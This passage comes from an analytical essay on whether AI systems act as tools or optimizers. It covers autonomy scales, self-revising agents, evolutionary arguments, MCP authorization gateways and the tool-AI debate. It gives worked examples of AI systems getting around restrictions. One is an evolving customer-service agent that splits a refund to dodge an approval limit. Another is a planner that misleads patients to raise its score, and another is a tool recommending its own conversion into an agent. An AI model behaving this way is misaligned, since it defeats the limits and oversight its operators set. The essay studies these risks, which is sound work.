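The fourth premise is that autonomy, evolution, ubiquity and interoperability give an optimizer more strategies and make it harder to correct. One worry behind it is that an agent that breaks rules only occasionally can still do a lot of damage if nobody checks its work for hours. Another is that a good test result means less if the system has changed since the test. But autopilots are autonomous and wheat evolves, and neither looks for a way around a restriction, so it matters what autonomy and evolution add and when.

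### Suleyman's four features

A similar list appears in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar. Khooshabeh and Underwood's (2025) review of the book, also titled *The Coming Wave*, lists four features that Suleyman thinks make AI and synthetic biology hard to contain. The technologies have asymmetric effects, so a few people can do what once took an army or an industry. They undergo "hyper-evolution", meaning they improve very fast. They are "omni-use", serving many purposes at once, and they are increasingly autonomous. Omni-use is close to ubiquity, since a technology with many uses tends to end up in many places. Suleyman's list includes asymmetry, which the fourth premise lacks, but omits interoperability.

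Suleyman uses "containment" to mean a society's control over how a technology spreads and what people do with it, through measures such as regulation, safety engineering and new forms of ownership. This differs from confining one system, as when a laboratory runs an agent on a computer with no internet connection. Another review, Air University's *The Coming Wave*, recounts one of his historical examples, the Ottoman Empire's failed attempt to restrict the printing press. People, not the presses, got around the restriction. A technology can escape a society's control while every machine involved stays inert, so this kind of history is poor evidence that a restricted AI system will look for a way around its restrictions.

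*AI’s Wave*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more critical. It expects historians of technology to find the wave metaphor simplistic, and it calls many of Suleyman's ten steps towards containment naive. For instance, he wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety, but the review considers international AI safety a far messier problem than landing on the moon. Air University's review says he overstates the threat. Khooshabeh and Underwood accept his account of the threat but doubt that nation-states can contain a technology that almost anyone could eventually use. The reviewers mostly discuss the scale of the danger and the remedies, and say little about whether any one of the four features would make a particular system harder to restrict.

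### Autonomy by degrees

AI systems can be free to act without step-by-step approval, free to choose their subgoals, or free to choose their final goals, and a system can have one of these freedoms without the others. A courier, for example, may drive all day without asking the office for permission at each turn, and may also choose which parcels to deliver first, but he can't decide to use the van for something other than deliveries.

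*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper grades autonomy on a scale, as engineers have long done. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale and traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

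Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a single agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user always asks it for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. The model and its software also stay the same, but the agent responds differently to obstacles at each level.

| Level | User's role | What happens when something blocks the work |
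|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user is running the work and decides what to do |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reports that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides whether to skip it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the work but asks the user for missing log-in details |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks for an access key, and if the user has none, it changes the analysis to avoid needing one |
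| 5 | Observer | The agent keeps trying solutions, or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle, while the user can only watch or switch it off |

When a route is blocked at level 2, the agent can no longer use it, much like a tool, while at level 5 the agent does what the third premise predicts. This difference supports the fourth premise, but it also shows that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent. Feng and colleagues stress that autonomy need not rise with capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

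Even a level 5 agent works on the user's request, so the scale has no level at which an agent chooses its own final goals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The argument doesn't depend on such agents, because an agent that takes its final goal from a person but chooses its own subgoals can adopt "get past the block" as one of them.

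Approving each step gives people more chances to notice an agent getting round a restriction. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to do it and a supervisor has a one in five chance of spotting a problem at each. The chance of missing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the supervisor sees only the finished work and has the same one in five chance of spotting the problem, the chance of missing it is 80%. The 11% figure assumes the supervisor stays equally alert throughout, which is optimistic. Feng and colleagues worry that people will stop paying attention and approve whatever appears. They also point out that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

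### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, although it then fell somewhat. The threshold did not jump when new models came out, which fits the view that autonomy depends on more than capability.

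New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving every action to stepping in when something went wrong. The agent also stopped by itself, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 12% of its stops were to ask for missing credentials or access, so it sometimes asks for help when it is blocked.

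Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest (87%), so people supervised agents least where the agents probably had the most ways to proceed. These figures are uncertain because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see any checks that its customers made elsewhere.

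METR's time horizon, which gaming made hard to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, has risen much faster than these working times. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. The slower rate would multiply the horizon by less than 4 in a year, and the faster rate by about 17.

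In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The leading models have reached that limit, so the trend has become hard to follow. A 320-minute horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 320 minutes, not to how long a model works alone. As Anthropic notes, METR measures this in an idealised setting with nobody to interrupt and no real consequences. The horizon therefore indicates how long and complicated a detour a system might manage, while how much of it anyone would see depends on the users' habits.

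### The autopilot

An aircraft's autopilot can hold a set height and heading for hours without anyone approving its corrections, but it is still much like a tool. It can counter gusts of wind because its designers built in that response, and if the pilot switches it off, it doesn't look for another way to control the aircraft.

Feng and colleagues give a similar example from software. An agent that can use only a calculator might run constantly in the background, doing huge numbers of sums without supervision. They say it has high autonomy but low agency, and by agency they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that has many software tools but keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

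A system has a larger set of strategies when it is free to choose subgoals and has software that can carry them out. Contrary to the premise, freedom from approval does not enlarge the set, because the calculator agent has the same options after a year as in its first minute. But freedom from approval does give a system time to try more of its options before anyone intervenes, which matters a good deal for a programming agent that works overnight with a command line.

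### What counts as evolution

When people say AI evolves, they may mean only that engineers keep improving it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of web browsers, which developed from Mosaic and Netscape Navigator into Chrome. People may also mean that models compete in a market, where customers abandon some and developers imitate others. In both cases, somebody decides to release or adopt each new version and can test it first.

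Some systems revise themselves while in use. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of development. In the first, developers train a model and leave it fixed after deployment. In the second, they update its weights after deployment. In the third, several agents with fixed weights work together by exchanging messages. In the fourth, a group of agents continually refines its own prompts, memory, use of software and ways of cooperating. According to the survey, current systems are still far from safe, open-ended self-evolution, and most research improves one component at a time.

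Fang and colleagues describe self-revision as a loop with four parts. The agent system receives inputs, such as a task and examples, and acts in an environment, which returns feedback. An optimiser then uses the feedback to change the agent. One of their examples is a customer-service agent that must keep up with new products and policies. Suppose the company scores this agent by the share of complaints it settles without help from staff, and forbids refunds above £50 without a manager's approval. Every night, the optimiser writes ten versions of the agent's instructions, tests them on recorded complaints and keeps the one with the highest score. One version tells the agent to settle large complaints in stages, so it splits a £90 refund into two payments of £45, neither of which needs approval. This version scores highest, and the agent starts using it the next morning.

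The manager tested this agent months ago, when it had different instructions. If she reads the new ones, she can delete the offending line. She could not do this if the change were in the model's weights. Fang and colleagues propose that safety should take priority over performance whenever an agent changes itself. Here, the company would have to check every new version against the purpose of the refund limit, because a check for single payments above £50 would let the two payments through. Feng and colleagues propose certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse whenever the agent's software or surroundings changed, so an agent that rewrites itself every night might need a new one each day.

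### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution will also affect what AI systems are like. His argument has four premises.

1. Natural selection operates on any population that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.
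2. AI systems will meet these conditions.
3. Competition between companies and between countries may make selection stronger than developers' efforts at safety.
4. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this.

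The premise about Lewontin's conditions is easy to accept. Companies want different models for different purposes, developers build new models from old code and data, and some models win more users than others. Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in a population without mentioning genes. If copying is exact, the equation becomes

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

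where *z* is the amount of the trait each member has and *w* is the number of copies it leaves. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, less responsible companies replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose that 10% of agents have the weaker rule and that companies copy those agents 20% more often. The covariance is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average *w* is 1.02, so the share of agents with the weaker rule rises by 0.018 / 1.02, from 10% to about 11.8%. After twelve generations it is about 50%, even if nobody wants this outcome and no agent plans it.

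Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already overrides safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that the chess program Deep Blue followed. Later chess programs learned to play on their own, and language models acquired abilities that surprised their developers. Each step improved performance and made the systems harder to understand. This history supports the premise about competition, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

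Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. He says an AI system that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly, which would make a power loom selfish too. He suggests that a system a company relies on for its daily operations will survive longer than one that is easy to switch off. The same is true of old accounting software, which stays in use because it is expensive to replace. If selfishness includes cases like these, Hendrycks's conclusion could be true of a world full of inert tools.

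### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler answers arguments of this kind in *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026. Drexler is an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, and he has also proposed organising AI as a set of services. He thinks people expect AI to behave like a creature because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution. An organism that fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so all organisms evolved to preserve themselves. AI developers select weights, designs, training methods and data according to how well the resulting system performs its tasks, not whether any particular system continues to exist.

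Improvements also spread differently in AI than in biological evolution, since one research team can adopt another's design as soon as it appears, whereas bats could never borrow the wings that birds evolved. Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals and expects it to produce systems that apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task. He does not conclude that they are safe, because systems selected to please people could damage people's judgement and independence, as social media already does by maximising engagement. Language models may also imitate the ambition and fear of death in the human writing they learn from. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive and flattering, which could lead it to confirm users' unrealistic beliefs.

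Hendrycks also expects training to reward models for telling people what they want to hear, and he lists appearing useful as a trait that helps a system to spread. The disagreement is over whether selection will also favour self-preservation and the pursuit of power. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks reaches the conclusion that it will by using "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover both blind selection and deliberate breeding, but only blind selection reliably produces selfish creatures. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet breeders have made many of them meek by not breeding from the aggressive ones.

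In the example of the weaker rule, if customers avoid agents that break the law, so that companies copy those agents 10% less often than the others, the lawbreaking agents' share falls from 10% to about 3% in twelve generations. Lewontin's conditions hold in both versions of the example, and the result depends on what the people selecting the agents can see and what they want. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

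The comparison with breeding is weaker for traits that people cannot see. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, and reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already. But the digital organisms in Ofria's tests evolved to look slow without having any motives to hide. The parallel is imperfect, because those organisms copied themselves and today's models do not. To spread among AI products, a hidden trait would have to go undetected in developers' tests and also attract more users, as a willingness to cut corners might.

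Drexler's account of selection seems mostly right about the drive to survive. The shutdown experiments are consistent with it, since the models in them reasoned largely about finishing their tasks. But the third premise doesn't require a survival drive. Drexler accepts that a system that acts on goals can have reasons to preserve itself or acquire resources, and denies only that an intelligent system must have such goals.

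He also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs to show only that some designs remain under control. Hendrycks accepts that some developers may build safe systems but fears that others will outcompete them. The argument doesn't answer this fear, because companies may not choose a safe design even if one exists.

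### Crops and bacteria

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* lists wheat, rice, dogs and cattle among the products of selective breeding. Selection has changed wheat greatly, but wheat does not plan, and a wheat plant that gets no water dies without looking for another supply. Evolution can therefore change what a thing does without making it an optimizer.

A population can get round a restriction even when none of its members can. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because the few that happen to survive the drug go on to multiply. This takes many variants and many failures, whereas a system that plans may find a way round at the first attempt. The survivors must also be able to reproduce without anyone's permission, unlike wheat, where the farmer decides which seed to sow next year.

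Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make this distinction for AI in *Evolvable AI*, separating "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry welcomes the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but thinks uncontrolled evolution is further off than they suggest. He and Friederich had already agreed that AI systems that copied themselves and competed for resources without supervision would be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against serious harm, an argument that may justify precautions but doesn't show that the danger is near.

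Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction until someone makes it measurable. They want risk assessments to examine both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve. Such an assessment would flag the customer-service agent, because its instructions vary every night, each version builds on the last, and the highest scorer replaces the rest. The company is still the breeder, because it sets the score and can stop the loop, but no one there chose to split the refunds.

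## Ubiquity and interoperability

A customer-service agent that splits refunds to get round a refund limit costs one shop some money. If the agent's supplier sent the same instructions to agents at ten thousand other shops, they would all be splitting refunds the next morning. The agent would then be ubiquitous, but it would have no new abilities. It would gain those by becoming interoperable with other systems, such as the shops' email and bank accounts, which would give it other ways round the limit.

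### What being everywhere adds

Ubiquity alone doesn't make AI different from an inert tool such as a hammer. Most homes have a hammer, and nearly all have electricity, which is at least as "omni-use" as AI in Suleyman's sense, yet both are inert. Electricity comes closest to being an exception, because when one line in a grid fails, the current shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them too. But this follows from the physics of circuits and serves no objective, and a house whose only cable breaks stays without power.

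Ubiquity means that one fault can affect many people. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which the same weakness makes several services fail under similar conditions, from propagation, in which trouble in one service causes trouble in another. AI is prone to common-mode failure when many products run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software to check drug doses, and each program has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in any year. If the programs are unrelated, about ten hospitals have a faulty one each year, and almost never more than 25. If every hospital uses the same model, none has a fault in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 do in the other year. The average is ten a year in both cases, but when the shared model fails, no hospital can ask another to check its doses.

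Having many copies can also make correction easier. A manufacturer that recalls a hammer has to reach every owner, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all its users at once. The developer can't do this for a model whose weights people have downloaded.

Even if one switch would stop every copy of an AI system, people may not want to use it. Suppose a clinic's AI booking system makes mistakes that cost £300 a day. If the receptionists can still take bookings by hand, switching the system off costs £100 a day, so the clinic switches it off. If the clinic has let the receptionists go, switching it off costs £1,000 a day, so the clinic keeps the faulty system until it is repaired. The number of clinics using the system does not directly affect this decision, because both losses grow in proportion. But if all the clinics have let their receptionists go, there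 may be no experienced staff left to hire, which makes switching off more expensive for each clinic.

### Use and dependence

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). American firms have taken up AI more slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used it from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey, shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% by 1 November.

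The last of these figures comes from a reworded question. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". An earlier change matters more for comparisons over time. Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable. Willison also calculated that, on average, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four.

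None of these figures measures dependence. The survey asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks, so a bakery that asked a chatbot for a slogan gives the same answer as a lender whose AI system decides every loan. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms actively used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey of American small businesses in which only 6% of the workers who used AI said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

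On this evidence, most firms could probably stop using AI without much trouble. But averages can hide a few firms that could not, and people may depend heavily on those firms. A survey asking how long a business could operate without its AI systems would be more informative.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how dependence might eventually become impossible to reverse. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably well off. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

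In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Workers spend what they earn, so firms make what workers want. If AI systems do most of the work, workers will earn less and have less influence on what firms produce. Firms that insist on close human supervision will also tend to lose business to firms that do not.

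AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. A state needs its citizens' taxes, and it needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Trouble in one system can spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend money on lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also backfire. Taxing AI profits to give everyone an income would help people pay their bills, but it would make them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

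All of this can happen while every AI system does exactly what its owner asked and none evades a restriction. Sufficiently capable inert tools would have the same effect. The optimizers in this account are mostly firms and governments. Kulveit and colleagues note that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. This is the earlier point about shadow prices, applied to companies instead of machines. Their argument therefore supports the narrower claim that widespread use can make AI harder to correct, but it does not show that AI systems are unlike tools.

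Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so a trend may stall, split or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. It seems to him sociologically implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

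The objection is a fair reason to doubt that the scenario is likely. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but their examples show only that it could backfire, not that it usually would. They also believe that people can still intervene, and propose tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. Still, resisting AI is harder for people who have come to rely on it, as in the example of the clinic without receptionists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which models the scenario as a chain of events, concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would fall to those who integrate AI into society and make sure people's needs are met.

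### From a request to an effect

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains that a model without software tools can only suggest steps, which the user then has to carry out. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. MCP is a shared message format, so a service that supports it can work with any AI application that also does.

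In the Model Context Protocol (2025), the host is the application that contains the model, such as a chat program, and a server is a program that offers the operations of some service, such as a calendar. The host runs a client to exchange messages with each server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the host adds their descriptions to the model's input. When the model produces a request to use a tool, the client passes it to the server. In an example in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, the message specifies a tool called "search" and the search term "otters". The server runs the search and returns the result, which the host adds to the model's input.

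A request to delete a customer's record has the same form, with a different tool name and argument. In both cases the model only produces text, and the effect occurs because a server has permission to act on that text.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol also affects how easily people can interrupt an agent. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision removed sessions, so each request now carries what the server needs to process it. If a task takes several requests, the server issues a label called a handle, which the later requests include. Composio points out that another copy of the server can then take over if the first becomes unavailable. This makes services more reliable, but it also means that shutting down one copy may not stop what an agent is doing.

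OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, show how much access a consumer product can now have. They are always on and work without prompting. According to Mediasat, a dot can monitor the user's email and calendar, browse the web on its own remote computer and, with permission, sign in to websites. Some users can also let it buy things, but they must confirm every payment.

### Counting the routes

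An agent connected to five services (email, a calendar, a file store, a customer database and a payment account), each with four operations, has 20 possible single steps. If it can repeat steps, it has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible three-step sequences. Most of these achieve nothing, but the total also leaves out a great many possibilities, because sending any email counts as the same step regardless of its recipient or content.

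A security team studies the sequences and bans 400 that look harmful, or 5% of the total. The company then connects five more services of the same size. There are now 40 single steps and 64,000 sequences of three, so the 400 bans cover about 0.6% of them. The 56,000 new sequences may all be harmless, but the team would have to check them to find out.

Banning a whole operation works better than banning sequences one by one. With 20 operations, banning one removes 1,141 of the 8,000 sequences, or 14%. But this share shrinks too as the number of operations grows, and with 40 operations, banning one removes only 7%.

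An allowlist, which permits the operations on it and blocks everything else, avoids this problem. If the team allows four operations, the agent has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of three. It still has 64 after the company connects five more services, because none of the new operations is on the list. The team has to think only about what an agent could do with the four allowed operations, not the other 36.

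### Limits at the interface

Those four operations can still be unsafe together. If they include reading customer records and sending email, the agent can send the records to anyone. The team could give these two operations to different agents, or it could allow email only to the company's own addresses. The second solution requires checking the details of each request as well as which tool it uses.

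Engineers are building checks of this kind for MCP. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* (2026) distinguishes verifying who is calling from deciding what the caller may do. An agent may hold a valid token that lets it call tools, but a separate check should decide whether it may delete this customer from this database now. In *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) propose a standard way to make that check. Before a tool runs, a gateway sends the request details to a separate program that applies the organisation's policy.

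Every MCP request has the same format, so one gateway can check requests to all the services. Interoperability therefore lets an agent reach more services, but it also gives people a convenient place to block its access. The gateway is effective only if the agent has no other way to reach the services. If the agent also has a command line and the right passwords, it can bypass the gateway and contact the payment account directly.

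To catch the split refund, the gateway would have to add up the refunds for each complaint. Because the protocol no longer has sessions, the gateway would need its own record of earlier requests.

Organisations don't have to use any of these protections. IntuitionLabs reports that MCP's authorization framework is optional and that the protocol only recommends human oversight of tool calls. An older feature, Roots, told servers which folders were relevant to a task but did not prevent them from using others. An engineer who took Roots for access control would have made the mistake the argument warns about, which is relying on a restriction that nothing enforced.

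### Agents that work with other agents

Giving each agent its own allowlist may not be enough if agents can pass work to one another. Suppose two agents each have four permitted operations, with none in common. Working alone, each can carry out 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 three-step sequences, for a total of 128. If each can ask the other to act, all eight operations can be combined into 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, 384 of which neither agent could carry out alone. One of these might involve reading customer records and emailing them to an outsider, which the team had tried to prevent by giving the two operations to different agents.

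Researchers know much less about groups of AI agents than about single ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects AI systems to routinely interact and adapt to one another, and argues that people have underestimated the risks. It classifies risks that arise only when several agents interact, or that take a different form or become much harder to manage when they do. It argues that the safety of even a single advanced system is far from solved, and that settings with many agents are strictly more complex.

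*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists some of the mechanisms. Agents' incentives can lead them into conflict or collusion, and connections between agents can let one failure set off others or create new security holes. One comment describes multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Another suggests that people may lose track of millions of autonomous agents, and a third argues that proper controls on deployed systems could mitigate coordinated cyberattacks. These are informed opinions that the survey did not test on working systems.

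The direct evidence is mixed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 collaborated, so groups of agents can depart from an assigned task together. But in Vaid's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test after seeing another agent's workaround succeed.

### Removing one property at a time

The argument against the tool view relies on five properties: optimization, from the second premise, and the four properties in the fourth premise. One way to rank them is to return to the example of the company whose AI system collects a rival's prices. In this version, the system has all five properties, and the company blocks the system's access to the rival's website. The table shows what would probably happen if the system lacked one property but kept the other four.

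| Property removed | What happens after the block |
|---|---|
| Optimization | The system requests the page every morning, gets an error and collects no prices |
| Interoperability | It looks for another source but can't reach one, though it may make up the prices |
| Autonomy | It suggests using an archive, and an employee decides whether to allow it |
| Evolution | It finds the archive, but it keeps no record of this and has to find it again next time |
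| Ubiquity | It finds the archive, but only one company's system does so |

Optimization comes first because without it the system never changes strategy, however many services it can reach and however long it runs unattended. Interoperability and autonomy come next because they let the system carry out a new strategy. Interoperability seems the more important of the two, since the system can't reach the archive without it. Removing autonomy only means that an employee has to approve what the system does, and the employee may approve whatever it suggests. Evolution and ubiquity come last because the system can get around the block without them, though they make the workaround last longer and spread further.

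Bacteria and Ofria's digital organisms got around restrictions without searching because selection did the optimizing, so they don't contradict this ranking. Similarly, the program that rewrites the customer-service agent's instructions optimizes the agent, so the company would also have to stop that program to remove optimization.

The ranking is also based only on whether a restriction fails. A ranking by the amount of harm could be quite different, and ubiquity might come first. The dose-checking model that 1,000 hospitals share has no strategy and never gets around a restriction, but in its one bad year it could do far more harm than an agent that copies a rival's prices from an archive.

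## Whether a capable AI can be built to remain a tool

Whether a system gets around a restriction depends most on optimization, the search for good options. Engineers can't simply leave this search out, because it is often what makes an AI system useful. They might instead keep it and remove the system's power to act on what it finds. People have argued since 2012 about whether this would work for very capable AI.

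### Karnofsky's tool mode

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he criticized the institute for assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle every kind of intellectual task, would be an agent. His model for AGI as a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

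In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. The tool's instructions don't include making P large in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He also thought people wouldn't need to confine it, unlike the "oracle" of earlier discussions, a question-answering AI with goals of its own.

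An AI can remain a tool only if programmers can separate the calculation from the action and the result is useful enough that people will settle for it. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software met both conditions, so people should picture AGI as a tool by default. He also answered some objections. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting them and explain why. If people used it to improve its own design, the process could end after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Someone might still build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but he doubted that a programmer so reckless would bother with a theory of safe agents. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop such people.

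### Choosing what to report

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, accepted that a tool might be the best design but denied that it was the obvious one or that it avoided the hard problems. Karnofsky had sketched his tool in a few lines of code, which go through every possible action, predict and score the outcome, and report the highest-scoring action. Yudkowsky counted four parts that the sketch left unexplained: one that understands what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good options without trying them all, and a function that explains the result. Even Google Maps, for example, plans a route without checking them all. On a hard problem, a planner returns a good answer that its shortcuts make easy to find, so the answer depends on the shortcuts as well as the goal.

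The last line of the sketch, which reports the winner, is also harder to write than it looks. If someone asks a chess program why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence that is supposed to produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check the reasoning. The system therefore has to select what to show them, and its designers need a good rule for that selection.

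Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show how such a rule can fail. A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. Because the prediction was accurate, a rule that rewards accuracy would reward this answer. Rewarding good outcomes instead would encourage lies that lead people to do the right thing.

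Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that an efficient plan for a large goal would be a long list of commands to type, laboratories to fund and emails to send, with no label such as "cure all diseases" or "kill everyone". People would therefore have to judge the plan by the system's summary of it. They couldn't train the system to summarise well by comparing its summaries, because they wouldn't know what the summaries described. A plan also fails if people abandon it halfway, so a search for successful plans would favour those that people won't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

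Readers of Armstrong's post noticed that these arguments depend on how the system scores its plans. Suppose an AI system advises patients who will live two more years without an operation and eight with it. If the system describes the operation honestly, 40% of them accept it, and if it hides how painful the recovery is, 90% do. If the designers score each description by how many years patients live on average, the honest one scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and the misleading one scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. If they instead score the recommendation by how long patients would live with the operation, it scores 8 with either description, so the system gains nothing by hiding the pain.

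Karnofsky seems to have had the second kind of scoring in mind, and his critics the first. The second removes the reason to mislead patients, but it doesn't reward honesty, so designers would still need to test the description separately. Developers can also easily adopt the first by accident, by rewarding whatever advice turns out well.

Reporting matters less when people can check an answer without understanding how the system found it. One of Armstrong's readers proposed a system that receives some axioms and a mathematical statement, returns a proof or disproof, and then resets. Another reader thought such a system wouldn't change the world until people gave it some physics, and that it might become very dangerous once it knew enough about the earth and human beings. A proof is also unusually easy to check, but nobody can check a plan for reforming a health service in the same way without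 carrying it out.

### Plans that include an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argued that even an honest tool might recommend its own replacement. Suppose a tool has to find the best plan for some goal using its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and fast, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. The plan need not make this explicit, and might just have the owner consult the tool so often that the tool is in effect in charge.

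One reader objected that a tool told to do something and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that a tool could stop its own calculation and still recommend a plan with lasting effects. He seems to be right, but a tool that openly lists the plan leaves the decision with its owner. The danger is greatest when the owner likes the plan or can't recognise it from the summary.

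### Gwern's two arguments

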